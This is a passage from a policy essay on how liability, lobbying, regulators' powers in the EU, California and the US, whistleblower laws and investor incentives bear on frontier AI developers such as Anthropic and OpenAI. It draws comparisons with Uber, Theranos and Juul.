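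Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. The European Union will try a strict version of this from December 9, 2026, when a person hurt by a defective product, including software, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But liability works badly when a disaster's damage exceeds the company's assets. The EU rules also compensate only individuals, so a business such as Hugging Face could not use them.

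The companies' lobbying on particular bills is a better test of their sincerity than their essays:

- **EU AI Act.** In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the law's "high risk" category.
- **California's SB 1047 (2024).** This bill would have required safety plans and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm occurred, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
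- **California's SB 53 (2025).** Anthropic endorsed this milder bill. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European commitments as already complying. He signed it.
- **A federal ban on state AI laws (2025).** OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

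OpenAI's record fits the charge of supporting regulation in general but resisting specific rules. Anthropic's fits less well, since it backed a binding law in its home state, though it also helped weaken a stronger one. Asking for rules is less risky for these companies than it would have been for Uber, whose service was already illegal in many cities.

### What regulators can already do

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, based on the $16.8 billion of third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports. The law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a capable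 model could escape it.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers tests inside a company. If they are right, the Commission could act on a finished product but not on the kind of testing that went wrong in July.

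The US government has acted fastest, with the least clear rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that set up voluntary government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1.

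This shows that a government can stop a frontier developer quickly, much as Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests about a week after the Tempe crash. Officials may still use that power badly. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, developers can't design their tests to meet the government's standard, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

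### Protection for employees

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a secret, lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and within days the company began releasing former employees from the promise. OpenAI's terms could keep people quiet without individual threats, whereas Theranos had to pay lawyers and private investigators to frighten its critics.

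SB 53 now protects some employees who report dangers to the state, federal authorities or their managers, without requiring them to show that the company broke a law. This partly closes a gap that Robbie Miller would have faced when he warned Uber about its test cars. But the law covers only staff whose work involves serious safety risks, and the danger generally has to be catastrophic. The law defines that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident, so a warning about danger to a single pedestrian would not qualify.

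EU whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 bill would protect a wider group of AI workers who report security flaws or dangers to the public. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of fraud against shareholders but not of a dangerous experiment as such.

None of these laws makes executives act on warnings. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the July break-in reached the right people, but the employees said nothing changed.

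### Where the comparison weakens

Large technology companies supply much of the money for frontier AI, and their motives differ from a venture fund's. Google and Broadcom both sell to Anthropic and bought its shares around the listing. Broadcom had also offered to help finance Anthropic's payments for Broadcom equipment, according to Zinner. A supplier profits when a developer uses more computing, whether or not the developer's shares ever rise. It therefore has a reason to favor growth, but not to want the developer to risk failure for a small chance of a huge return.

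Venture and investment firms remain important too. Anthropic (2026) announced that Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led a $65 billion round in May 2026 that valued it at $965 billion. Those investors can't expect the sixtyfold return that a small venture fund depends on, because Anthropic would have to be worth about $58 trillion, or roughly half of the world's yearly economic output. Their position is closer to Benchmark's at Uber in 2017, with a very large stake to protect. That ought to make them more careful about scandals, though Benchmark became careful only after tolerating them for years.

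The possible harm from AI is also much larger. Uber rewrote its software after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Theranos voided test results after patients had received them, but a company can't learn from a catastrophe of the size Anthropic's filing describes. Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is, and the older cases don't help estimate it. They are more useful for understanding incentives, because limited liability's protection of investors matters more as the possible harm grows.

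The founders' stated purpose is probably the best reason to expect AI developers to behave differently. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they set up a body that can outvote them on the choice of directors, which neither Kalanick nor Neumann sought. But a sincere mission doesn't remove the pressure to grow. Juul's device helped some smokers quit, yet the company kept selling mint pods in shops while teenagers were buying them.

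Amodei says that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that slowing down has to happen across the industry. Fried and Reiter lend support to this view, arguing that if a guarded company gives up a profitable but risky project, an unguarded competitor will rush to take it. But every developer can use the same reasoning as an excuse to keep going until a law stops all of them.
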